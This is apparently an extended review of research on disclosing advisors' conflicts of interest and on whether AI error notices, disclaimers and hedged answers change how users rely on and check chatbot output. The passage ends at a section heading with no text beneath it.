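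In the sixth experiment, participants imagined that their daughter had been in a minor car accident and that an emergency room doctor advised against a neck scan. They rated their trust in him at 5.69 out of 7 if he added that he received a payment for each scan, as in most hospitals, compared with 5.29 if he didn't. No group heard about the payment without being told that it was common, so the experiment can't show how much that excuse affected trust.

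If clients excuse a conflict because they believe everyone in the industry has it, they will treat honest advisors more fairly, but they will also be easier on dishonest ones, and no advisor will gain much by refusing the money. The disclosure penalty is unfair to an honest advisor who has a conflict, but it also helps deter other advisors from having conflicts. The penalty does the most good when advisors can choose whether to have a conflict and clients can choose among advisors.

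### Professional duty

When advisors can't avoid conflicts, whether disclosure improves or worsens their advice may depend on what they think their job requires. In her 2019 experiments, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where the perceived norm was to put clients first, and increased it where the norm was to look after oneself. She argues that disclosure reminds advisors of the norm in their setting. In *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), she adds that these studies included working advisors doing tasks relevant to their own fields.

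This account can explain why students in the coin experiment exaggerated more after disclosure. They were strangers playing a game for money, so they had no professional duty for disclosure to remind them of. Moral licensing also explains their behavior, but it predicts that a doctor who discloses a fee will feel freer to recommend the treatment that pays her, while Sah's account predicts that she will be more careful.

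Cain and Banker point out a flaw in some of Sah's designs. The medical advisors learned that one option was clearly better for the patient than the one that paid them, while the financial advisors could more easily believe in the option that paid. The medical advisors' restraint could have come from their professional norms or from the lack of an excuse. In other designs, Sah made bad advice equally hard to excuse in both settings, and Cain and Banker accept that disclosure then reduced deliberate lying under medical norms. They doubt disclosure would help doctors who don't realize they are biased.

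Sah's experience as a young doctor in Britain partly supports that doubt. She and her colleagues regularly accepted free meals and stationery from drug companies, confident that their professionalism would protect them from influence. A reminder to put patients first would not have helped if they believed they were already doing so.

### Sanctions, reputation and competition

Another way to restrain a conflicted advisor is to penalize her for bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as financial advisors and investors. The investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could put any number of them into a risky asset. He also had to guess a hidden number. His investment doubled if his guess was within 10 of that number and halved otherwise. Only the advisor knew that the number was between 26 and 50. She received a bonus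 of 40% of his guess, but only if he invested.

The experiment varied whether investors knew about the bonus and whether they could arrange in advance to have the advisor fined 25 points if her advice was off by more than 10. An investor who arranged the fine paid 10 points if his investment lost money, and got nothing back. In the table, bias is the distance between the advice and 38, the middle of the range the advisor knew. The hidden number was 32.

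| | Bias in advice | Investor's error | Investor's pay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| No disclosure, fines possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure, fines possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure alone did not make the advice worse, although it had in the coin experiment. Church and Kuang attribute this to the investor's freedom not to invest. An advisor who looked greedy risked losing her whole bonus. When fines were not possible, 22% of investors who knew about the bonus put no points into the asset, while everyone who didn't know about it invested.

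Advice was least biased when investors knew about the bonus and could also impose a fine. The bias in that group was significantly smaller than in the other three groups combined (*p* = .04), but this doesn't establish that the fine added anything to disclosure. The bias was 5 points smaller than with disclosure alone, and judging by the spread of the data, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

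The fine may also have worked partly because advisors overestimated their risk of being fined. Persuading an investor to go from 38 to 100 would have earned an advisor about 25 more points, roughly the size of the fine. But only 15% of investors who knew about the bonus arranged for a fine, so an advisor who gave bad advice would have lost less than 4 points on average. The students played only once, so they could not learn this. Kartal and Tremewan's advisors had time to learn how rarely advisees punished them, and they became less honest.

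Repetition can also help advisees by letting advisors build reputations. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure on advice, but then found that the effect shrank or even reversed as people gained experience and advisors had reputations to protect. They also found that reputations can form more easily when conflicts stay hidden.

Deck and Tracy gave reputation a larger role and still found that disclosure did harm. In each round of their experiment, two advisors looked at photographs of two jars of coins and estimated the value of each. Two advisees each used star ratings from earlier rounds to choose an advisor, saw that advisor's estimates, and picked a jar. An advisor earned 75 cents each time an advisee chose her and another 50 cents if that advisee then picked Jar A. Afterwards, the advisee learned the value of his jar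 and the approximate value of the other, and gave the advisor one to five stars.

Advisors valued the same jar about 52 cents more as Jar A than as Jar B when the bonus was disclosed, but no more when it was hidden. The jars held almost $18 on average, so the slant was only about 3%. In both conditions, each extra star over a rival raised an advisor's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points. Disclosure led advisors to slant their estimates even though they had just as much reason to protect their reputations.

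For any given pair of estimates, advisees were about 12 percentage points more likely to pick Jar A when they knew that the advisor gained from it. Deck and Tracy suggest that some advisees wanted to help the advisor earn more. If so, the panhandler effect can occur without a face-to-face meeting. It cost little here, though, because the two jars were often close in value and the advisee could not see either.

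The experiment had only 18 advisors in each condition, and in some analyses the slant was marginally significant. As Deck and Tracy note, advisors earned more from being chosen than from steering the choice, which may be why reputation alone kept them honest. The result might not hold for an advisor who earns most of her income from commissions.

### When disclosure changes nothing

Disclosure should have little effect if advisors don't expect advisees to react and don't feel freer to mislead them. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, Ismayilov and Potters measured how advisors expected advisees to respond, which researchers have to guess in most experiments. Advisors did not expect disclosure to change much, and they did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

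Neither strategic exaggeration nor moral licensing appeared in this experiment, and neither did the harm they explain elsewhere, which suggests that disclosure does not automatically produce them. Sah and Loewenstein likewise found no sign of licensing among advisors who had chosen their conflicts. They suggest that an advisor can more easily excuse her bias when someone else imposed the conflict on her. The comparison is imperfect, because advisors who accept a conflict they must disclose may already differ from those who accept one in secret.

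### Do the favorable experiments rely on obvious lies?

Cain and Banker argue that the experiments favorable to disclosure are unrealistic because they make it too clear that the advisor is lying. Real advisors are often biased without knowing it, and their clients seldom find out whether a bad result came from bias or bad luck. In the coin experiment, unlike in those experiments, an advisor who named a high figure might have believed it.

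The objection is strong against Church and Kuang's study. Their advisors knew that the number could not exceed 50, so any higher figure was a lie, and an advisor who gave one was certain to be fined if the investor had arranged for it. Church and Kuang acknowledge that sanctions may be less of a threat where bad advice is hard to prove. According to Cain and Banker, Koch and Schmidt's design has a similar weakness. Advisors in that study knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback after each round often exposed those who went outside it, which matters because disclosing a conflict does more damage to an advisor whom the client has just caught lying.

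Deck and Tracy's experiment partly fits the objection. A slant of 52 cents was almost impossible to detect, since people who guessed the jars' values without any incentive to mislead were off by about $3 on average. Disclosure did harm there, even with ratings. But a slant would have been just as hard to detect when the bonus was hidden, and advisors didn't slant their estimates at all then. Advisors could exaggerate safely because the slant was hard to detect, but that doesn't explain why they did so only when the bonus was disclosed.

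Disclosure can also fail when advisors know they are misleading their clients. In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, advisors knew the exact number of dots, so every exaggeration was deliberate, and disclosure still tripled the average overstatement. In the die-roll experiments, which Cain helped to design, advisors could see that they were recommending the worse lottery, and disclosure made advisees more likely to choose it. The experiments by Church and Kuang and by Koch and Schmidt added a way for clients to catch or punish the advisor. Cain and Banker's objection is best understood as a doubt about how often clients can do either.

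This criticism applies less when advisors refuse conflicts. An advisor can turn down a payment simply because she dislikes the thought of telling clients about it, even if she doesn't recognize her own bias. Still, most of Sah and Loewenstein's advisors who refused gave ethical reasons, and they knew that the payment rewarded them for misleading someone. A doctor who is sure that a consulting fee won't affect her prescriptions wouldn't have those ethical concerns, so her main reason to refuse it would be to protect her reputation.

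### Patients who were told and did not mind

Whether a doctor has to worry about her reputation depends on her patients. In the Cleveland Clinic trial, mailed disclosures did not change patients' trust, which suggests that she usually doesn't have to worry.

The hospital had tested the letter's wording on patients. Sah, who helped run the trial, reports that 57% of patients knew about their physician's financial ties, a large effect for a single letter. Trust did not fall, even among new patients and those who remembered the letter. About two-thirds said such disclosures did not influence their medical decisions.

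Sah attributes this to the difficulty of finding another doctor, and cites earlier work in which people trusted their first advisor more when a second opinion cost more. The physicians lost no trust by keeping their ties. By Kartal and Tremewan's reasoning, disclosure gives advisors no reason to refuse payment when patients keep following paid advice, as these patients did.

### Removing conflicts instead of disclosing them

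Many researchers who study disclosure would prefer that advisers had fewer conflicts to disclose. Sah and Feiler want to keep disclosure rules but argue that laws and policies to eliminate conflicts should come first. Sah adds that disclosure leaves clients to work out what to do with the information and can make institutions complacent, since they may feel they have dealt with a conflict once they have disclosed it.

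Removing a conflict protects clients whether or not they read the disclosure notice. It also works against bias that advisors don't notice in themselves, the kind that worries Cain and Banker most. Some journals have removed conflicts. Kartal and Tremewan report that *The New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't let people write editorials that discuss a company's products if they have financial ties to that company. Several other journals refuse research funded by the tobacco industry. Marcia Angell, then the editor of the *New England Journal*, wrote in 2000 that disclosure was not enough to deal with possible bias.

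Bans have drawbacks too. A rule that excludes every scientist who takes company money also excludes the knowledge of those who report their findings accurately. Several senators raised a similar concern about disclosure when the US workplace safety agency asked people who submitted evidence on silica dust to name their funders. They protested that the answers would bias the agency's judgment. Bans are also harder to apply to conflicts that are part of how a profession earns its living. A hospital can forbid gifts from drug companies more easily than it can stop charging for scans, and no rule can remove a surgeon's preference for surgery.

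Deck and Tracy suggest a third remedy, competition, which may deal with conflicts better than disclosure does, because ratings kept the advisors in their study honest until disclosure began. For competition to work, clients would have to be able to judge, at least roughly, the advice they received. Advisees in the study learned what their jar was worth within minutes, but an investor may wait decades to find out whether his pension plan was a good one.

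Disclosing conflicts and removing them can also support each other. Robertson concludes from his jar experiments that disclosure mandates should be narrow, and that they help laypeople most when unbiased advisors are also available. Clients who can easily switch advisors can act on a disclosure, and advisors without conflicts have a reason to advertise that they have none. Sah therefore recommends making it cheap and simple for people to find such advisors. She also stresses timing, because advisors are more likely to refuse a payment if they know at the time of the offer that they will have to disclose it. Often they accept the money long before the question of disclosure comes up.

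## Standing notices that an AI can make mistakes

A notice that an AI can make mistakes doesn't pressure people to follow the AI's advice, but it may not stop them from following it either. The most familiar example appears with ChatGPT's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." ChatGPT has also used a milder version, "Consider checking important information." Both are standing notices, meaning they stay the same whether the answer is good or bad.

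A standing notice can improve a decision only if the user sees it, learns something from it, doubts the answer in front of him, checks that answer, and changes his mind if he finds an error. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. But their table lists the three experiments that tested a general warning as measuring only reliance, so evidence about the earlier steps has to come from other sources.

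### Noticing and remembering the notice

In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which an invented chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. Later, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources.

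Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, had the same problem in three experiments, which Henestrosa (2025) describes in full in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*. Participants read a short introduction to AI that writes text, and then an article that AI had supposedly written, alone or with a human. For some, the introduction covered the AI's limitations. In the first experiment, 284 of 657 participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the introduction had stressed the AI's strengths, its weaknesses or neither. Some of them had probably read it carefully, since a plain definition of the technology can sound like praise. The third experiment used a fairer test, asking participants to pick out two statements from the introduction, but 154 of the 665 people who had passed the other checks still failed it.

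Someone who forgets a notice may still have seen it. But these participants had to read the introduction before continuing, and the questions followed immediately. A single line at the edge of a chat window probably gets less attention.

Remembering the notice made little difference, though. The sunscreen results were much the same among people who passed the recall question. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle analyzed only participants who remembered the introduction, and still found hardly any effect on how credible the article seemed. Excluding people who forgot can distort a comparison, because those who remember a warning may differ from those who remember a neutral text. But if poor attention were the main obstacle, the effect should have been stronger among people who paid attention.

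### What people already know

A notice can also fail because readers already know the information in it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Most believed that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes up things that don't exist and contradicts experts. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

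Most users already know more than the notice contains. The statement that ChatGPT can make mistakes is true whether ChatGPT is wrong once in ten thousand answers or every other time. Someone who assumes an error rate of 1% and someone who assumes 20% can both agree with it, so neither has a reason to change their estimate.

Telling people to check an AI's answers may be more useful than telling them it can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues showed people possible notices and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to suggestions to check results and give feedback. The researchers work for Google, which has an interest in how such notices look, and for the research institute of the Ad Council, a US advertising nonprofit. The study measured what people liked to read, which may not be what makes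 them careful.

Blanchard and colleagues add that the organization that posts a disclaimer also markets the system. If its advertising presents the system as reliable or already vetted, users may assume that someone has checked the answers. An experiment that shows users the notice without the advertising may therefore overstate the notice's effect in ordinary use.

### From doubt about AI to doubt about an answer

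Someone can believe that AI often makes mistakes and still see nothing wrong with a particular answer it gives. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, measured these two beliefs separately. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or a harmless one about a retiring radio host.

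Some readers of the misleading article learned that ChatGPT had written it and then saw ChatGPT's actual notice. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes invent things. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and answered eight questions about their trust in AI-generated content.

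A second experiment, with 620 people, left out the notice and tested a longer passage about AI's flaws, a 77-word correction after a misleading article, and both together. The article contained seven arguments with invented evidence, such as a 30% increase in innovation and patent filings supposedly found in a study by a nonexistent professor. The table compares each group with people who read the same article, also attributed to ChatGPT, without a warning or correction.

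| | General trust in AI content | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's notice (experiment 1) | No significant change (*p* = .11) | No significant change (*p* = .64) |
| Passage on AI's flaws (experiment 1) | Fell | No significant change (*p* = .60) |
| Longer passage on AI's flaws (experiment 2) | Fell | No significant change (*p* = .07) |
| Correction (experiment 2) | No significant change | Fell |
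| Longer passage and correction (experiment 2) | Fell | Fell |

When people read a long explanation of AI's flaws, their general trust fell without a clear fall in the article's influence. This did not happen when they read the notice. Spearing and colleagues calculated how much better their data on the notice fit the assumption of no effect than the assumption of some effect. The ratio was 5.8 for agreement with the article, which is moderate evidence that the notice did not affect agreement, but only 1.6 for general trust, so the notice may have lowered trust a little.

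Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. This fits the finding that the article was about as persuasive when attributed to a human, "Alex Kennedy", as when attributed to ChatGPT. Readers were apparently responding to the arguments, and a warning about the author did not refute them. Readers who had both the passage and the correction ended up with views close to those of people who had never seen the article. General doubt may therefore be useful once someone has pointed out a specific problem.

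The evidence that the correction reduced agreement more than the passage did is weaker. In the second experiment, the correction significantly reduced agreement and the passage did not, but the difference between the two was not significant (*p* = .41). Agreement with an economic policy also depends on political values, which a notice about AI gives people no reason to change. A notice might have more effect on factual questions, such as the date of a flight.

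The German sunscreen experiment tested the notice with factual information. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. People who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitude to chatbots had a much larger effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot (0.55) than the notice did (0.07), on a scale where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.4 is a large one.

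This null result is hard to count as a failure, because ChatAI's information was correct and people would have been worse informed if the notice had made them disbelieve it. An experiment has to include wrong answers to show that a notice protects people, and right answers too to show that it doesn't also make them doubt accurate information.

Of Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's three experiments, only the third included a group that read no introduction. Its 512 German-speaking adult participants read an article by OpenAI's GPT-4 on social media and mental health. A basic description of AI made no difference compared with no introduction, and no version of the introduction significantly changed the article's credibility. People who had read about the AI's limitations rated the article's author as somewhat more credible than the others did, perhaps because they took the admission as a sign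 of honesty.

An earlier experiment in the series, with 409 Americans, gave a different result. A description of AI's limitations lowered the author's credibility when the author was an AI working alone, but not when a human had supposedly checked and revised the text. Readers may have understood the warning but assumed that the human would catch the AI's mistakes. This explanation is tentative, since the groups were uneven in size, partly because many people didn't notice that a human had been involved.

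The content of an answer seems to raise doubt more readily than a disclaimer does. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. One answer dismissed a patient's heartburn as nothing to worry about but added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion, and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. About 88% said the same of a wrong answer about a rash, even though that answer had no disclaimer. Most people had recognized both answers as inaccurate.

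Participants recognized other errors less often. One answer attributed headaches with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Only 42% of participants thought it was inaccurate, while 36% thought it was accurate. A notice could help most with plausible errors like this one, because nothing in the answer gives the user a reason to doubt it. Denecke and Gabarron's survey can't show whether a disclaimer would have helped, because they did not vary disclaimers independently of the medical problem, the tone and the accuracy of the advice, and participants only imagined what they would do.

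### From doubt to checking

About 75% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking AI output said they do so at least some of the time, for example against other websites. This suggests that users don't simply accept whatever a chatbot tells them. But "some of the time" could include people who check every medication dose as well as people who once looked up a film. People may also overstate how careful they are.

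In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's behavior instead of asking them about it. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

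Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on characteristics they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every time, in part because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never checked. Overreliance and underreliance both persisted, even though people had easy access to a search engine.

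Yazan and colleagues did not test a notice, but their result implies that one would be unnecessary for people who always check an AI's answers and would have to change a settled habit in people who never do. Checking also did not guarantee a correct answer. Participants who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the sources.

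Many people who don't check have a good reason. Checking takes time, and it is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a search would catch 80% of its errors, and acting on an error would waste an hour of the user's time. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or 2.4 minutes. If the search takes three minutes, the user does better to skip it. Even if the notice raised his estimate of the error rate from 1% to 5%, he would still be right not to check. But if acting on an error would waste ten hours, checking saves 24 minutes on average, and he should do it every time.

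ChatGPT's advice to check "important" information fits this reasoning, because the harm an error would cause matters as much as its probability. But users must judge what is important, which is easy for a question about medication and harder when a small detail, such as a citation in a long document, turns out to matter later. The reasoning also implies that as systems become more accurate, users will have less reason to check any single answer and will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

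Even people with a professional duty to check AI output sometimes fail to do so. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had collected 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. The number of filings in which lawyers used AI and did check is unknown, so the database can't be used to estimate how common the lapse is. But few lawyers can have been unaware of the problem by then, so awareness does not eliminate it. Courts have treated these errors as the lawyers' own failure to verify.

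Customers have received more sympathy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues also describe, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

### From the notice to the decision

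In their trial, Kıyak and colleagues tested directly whether ChatGPT's notice changes decisions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written so that the patient showed signs of two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback under ChatGPT's name explained why the other was correct, and the student could then switch. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the feedback with or without ChatGPT's notice displayed prominently.

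Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio for switching was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59.

That interval is wide. If 15.3% of diagnoses change without a notice, the lower end of the interval (an odds ratio of 0.46) means that about 8% change with one, and the upper end (2.59) means that about 32% do. The trial is therefore compatible with a notice either halving or doubling the influence of ChatGPT's advice. To detect a fall from 15% to 10% reliably, researchers would need about 680 independent decisions in each group. This trial had about 280 per group if the groups were equal, and the decisions were not independent because each student made three. The paper's title declares that the warnings fail, but the data are too imprecise to show that.

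Kıyak and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice experiments.

The comparison with 0.30 is less informative than it looks, because someone estimating a date can move part of the way toward the advice, while a student choosing between two diagnoses can only stay or switch. Each diagnosis decision has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average of 0.15 is the share of diagnoses that changed. A student whose confidence in his diagnosis fell from 95% to 60% would count as having ignored the advice. Students may also have kept their diagnoses because the cases fit both, whatever they thought of ChatGPT. A 15% rate of switching is also high enough that it could still fall.

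The notice may still have affected how students thought about the advice. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .059). If the difference is real, the notice prompted some students to explain their disagreement with advice they would have rejected anyway.

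If the floor explanation is right, a notice should do more among people who rely heavily on AI. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found some support for this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems from the US law school admission test and on numerical estimates from images. When a disclaimer was always visible, fewer people changed their estimates to match the model's exactly. So a standing notice can change behavior, at least where many people would otherwise adopt the advice in full.

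Blanchard and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the disclaimer, like two other measures, reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. This is expected, because a standing notice doesn't identify which answers are bad. In some groups, people even became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

People can also doubt an AI's answer and still accept it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people used a language model to solve quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips. The researchers had made the model insert plausible errors. Participants who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and read the task carelessly. Some hesitated over an error and then accepted it anyway.

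### Does the notice wear off?

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. ChatGPT's users see the same notice repeatedly, mostly alongside answers that cause them no trouble, so they probably stop reading it. But there is little direct evidence of habituation to AI notices, because experiments typically show people a notice once or a few times in a single sitting.

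*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims to find signs that the response to a disclaimer wears off. In a survey, 52 people, most of them highly educated, read short texts on finance, medicine and AI and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference. The claim rests on an average rating of 3.11 out of 5 for a banner above the AI texts, compared with 3.12 where there was no disclaimer. A gap of 0.01 is not evidence of any effect. Participants also reported moderate influence when there was no disclaimer, so their ratings are not a reliable measure of the influence of real ones. In any case, a survey that each person takes once cannot show a response wearing off over months.

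Some older results suggest that notices can have little effect even when they are new, though habituation may weaken them further. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle ran their first two experiments in November 2021 and July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so participants could not have grown tired of its notice. Yet many misremembered what they had read about AI, and descriptions of AI's limitations had little effect on how credible participants found the articles.

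ChatGPT's standing notice complicates the newer experiments. Many of the students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial had presumably used ChatGPT and seen its notice before, including those in the group that wasn't shown one. Such a trial measures the effect of one more reminder. It can't show what would happen if the notice had never existed, since everyone may already have learned what it says.

A company could test the notice's effect by hiding it from a random selection of new users for several months. It could compare how often the two groups open sources, question an answer or ask for a correction, and whether any difference shrinks over time. According to research that Denecke and Gabarron cite, many commercial chatbots no longer show medical disclaimers, despite the lack of evidence on whether these protected anyone.

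## Warnings and stated uncertainty inside the answer

Unlike a standing notice, a warning attached to a single answer can be stronger when the system is more likely to be wrong. This could help users reject wrong answers and keep right ones, depending on how closely the warnings match the errors and how users respond to them.

### Why less reliance is not always better

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Its users accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and when they reject a wrong answer, they find the right one half the time. They get 72 questions right by accepting right answers and 3 more from the 6 wrong answers they reject, for a total of 75.

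Suppose a notice makes them warier of every answer, and both acceptance rates fall by ten points. They accept 64 right answers, reject 8 wrong ones and solve 4 of those 8 questions, for a total of 68 correct. Overreliance falls, since they accept 12 wrong answers instead of 14, but they get seven fewer questions right.

Rejecting a right answer costs the user one question, and rejecting a wrong one gains him half a question on average. So rejecting an answer pays only if

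chance that it is right < chance that it is wrong × chance that the user then finds the right answer

If users solve half of the questions on which they reject a wrong answer, the AI's answer must have less than a one-in-three chance of being right.

A warning that appears mostly on wrong answers can meet this condition. Suppose it appears on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the 80 right ones, and lowers acceptance of those answers by 40 percentage points. Users would get 2 questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and 3 right that they would otherwise have got wrong, for a total of 76 correct. If the warning appeared on 30 right answers instead of 5, they would lose 12 and gain 3, and their total would be 66, lower than with the general notice.

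These calculations assume that a warned user rejects the answer. If he checks it in a reliable source instead, he keeps the right answers, corrects the wrong ones, and loses only the time spent checking.

The calculation of accuracy also changes when questions have only two possible answers, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer then has the right one. If the AI is right exactly half the time, accuracy stays the same when acceptance of its right answers and acceptance of its wrong answers fall by the same amount. Three of the experiments below used this design, so a rise in accuracy in them means that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

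### A disclaimer in every answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared its disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. Some saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

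- a disclaimer at the end of the advice, reminding them to verify it
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an implicit answer, meaning that the advice gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion.

The researchers chose the advice for the logic questions so that half of it was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The ratio is the first row divided by the second, so a higher ratio means participants followed the advice more selectively.

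| Logic questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| *p*, ratio compared with plain advice | | .04 | .2 | .09 |

Overreliance fell in all three groups, though only with borderline significance in the disclaimer group. People in the highlighting and implicit-answer groups also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but these drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

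The evidence for that improvement is weak. The researchers compared the ratio with plain advice 12 times across the two tasks and did not correct for the number of tests. The tests are not entirely independent, but if they were, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below .05 almost half the time. No group's final answers were statistically significantly more accurate than those given with plain advice.

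The ratio can also mislead. In the worked example, the general notice raises it from 1.29 (90/70) to 1.33 (80/60), even though users get fewer questions right. This flaw doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because both rates moved in the right direction in that case.

If the disclaimer did help, it may have done so by prompting people to reread the argument, since a logic question contains everything they need to check the answer. People can't fully check an estimate of the number of beans in a jar from a photograph, which would explain why none of the interventions improved the ratio on the estimation task.

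On that task, people mostly just relied on the advice less. With the implicit answer, participants had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves to find out what the model recommended, and many apparently did not bother. The share who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. With the disclaimer, the share who almost completely adopted unhelpful advice fell from 32% to 21%. The share who almost completely adopted helpful advice went from 47% to 39%, which was not a significant change.

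An earlier classroom test also suggested that a disclaimer might help. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for a graded assignment on databases. For half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

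The tutor handled this question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05, while the others lost 0.14 (*p* = .06). Those who saw it also wrote longer messages to the tutor (an average of 26 words, compared with 22), perhaps because they explained their own thinking more. But because the advice was mostly bad, the test can't show whether the disclaimer would also have led students to reject good advice.

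### Describing what a system can and cannot do

A developer could also describe the kinds of questions on which a system tends to fail. Users could then be more careful with those questions without a warning on each answer. The classroom test included something close to this, as some students read the tutor's full instructions or a summary of its goals and restrictions, such as not giving direct solutions, before using it.

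Neither version protected students from the tutor's bad advice, though those who read the full instructions gained less unwarranted confidence in their answers. Compared with students who had read an unrelated text, students who read either version expected the tutor to be more helpful at first and were more disappointed by it afterwards. A list of goals describes what the developer intends a tutor to do, which is little help in predicting its mistakes. When asked what else they would have liked to know, many students wanted statistics on the tutor's accuracy, and one suggested a percentage for its confidence in each answer.

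### "I'm not sure, but"

An answer's wording can also express uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, while the other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. In two of these three groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

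People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% of questions versus 80.9%) and were more accurate (72.8% versus 63.9%). Both differences were significant. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, and neither figure differed significantly from the group without hedges. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so it remains unclear whether first-person hedges work better.

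Each question in this experiment had two possible answers and the AI was right half the time, so the higher accuracy means that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges were placed at random, so they could not have helped people identify the right answers. It is more likely that people checked the answers. Those who saw first-person hedges said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

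They were also almost as accurate on the answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). Seeing a hedge now and then may have reminded them to check every answer more carefully, not just the hedged ones. This explanation is tentative because the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how often they searched.

People without AI did at least as well, with an accuracy of 74.2%. They based 93% of their answers on an internet search, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. Those who saw unhedged answers had largely replaced internet search, a better source, with an AI that was wrong half the time. Hedging the AI's answers prevented most of the resulting loss in accuracy.

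The hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, their intention to rely on it was 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.25 without them. This reluctance is reasonable for a system this inaccurate, but would be a loss if the system were better than the alternatives. A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human, and someone who believes this has little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

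### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

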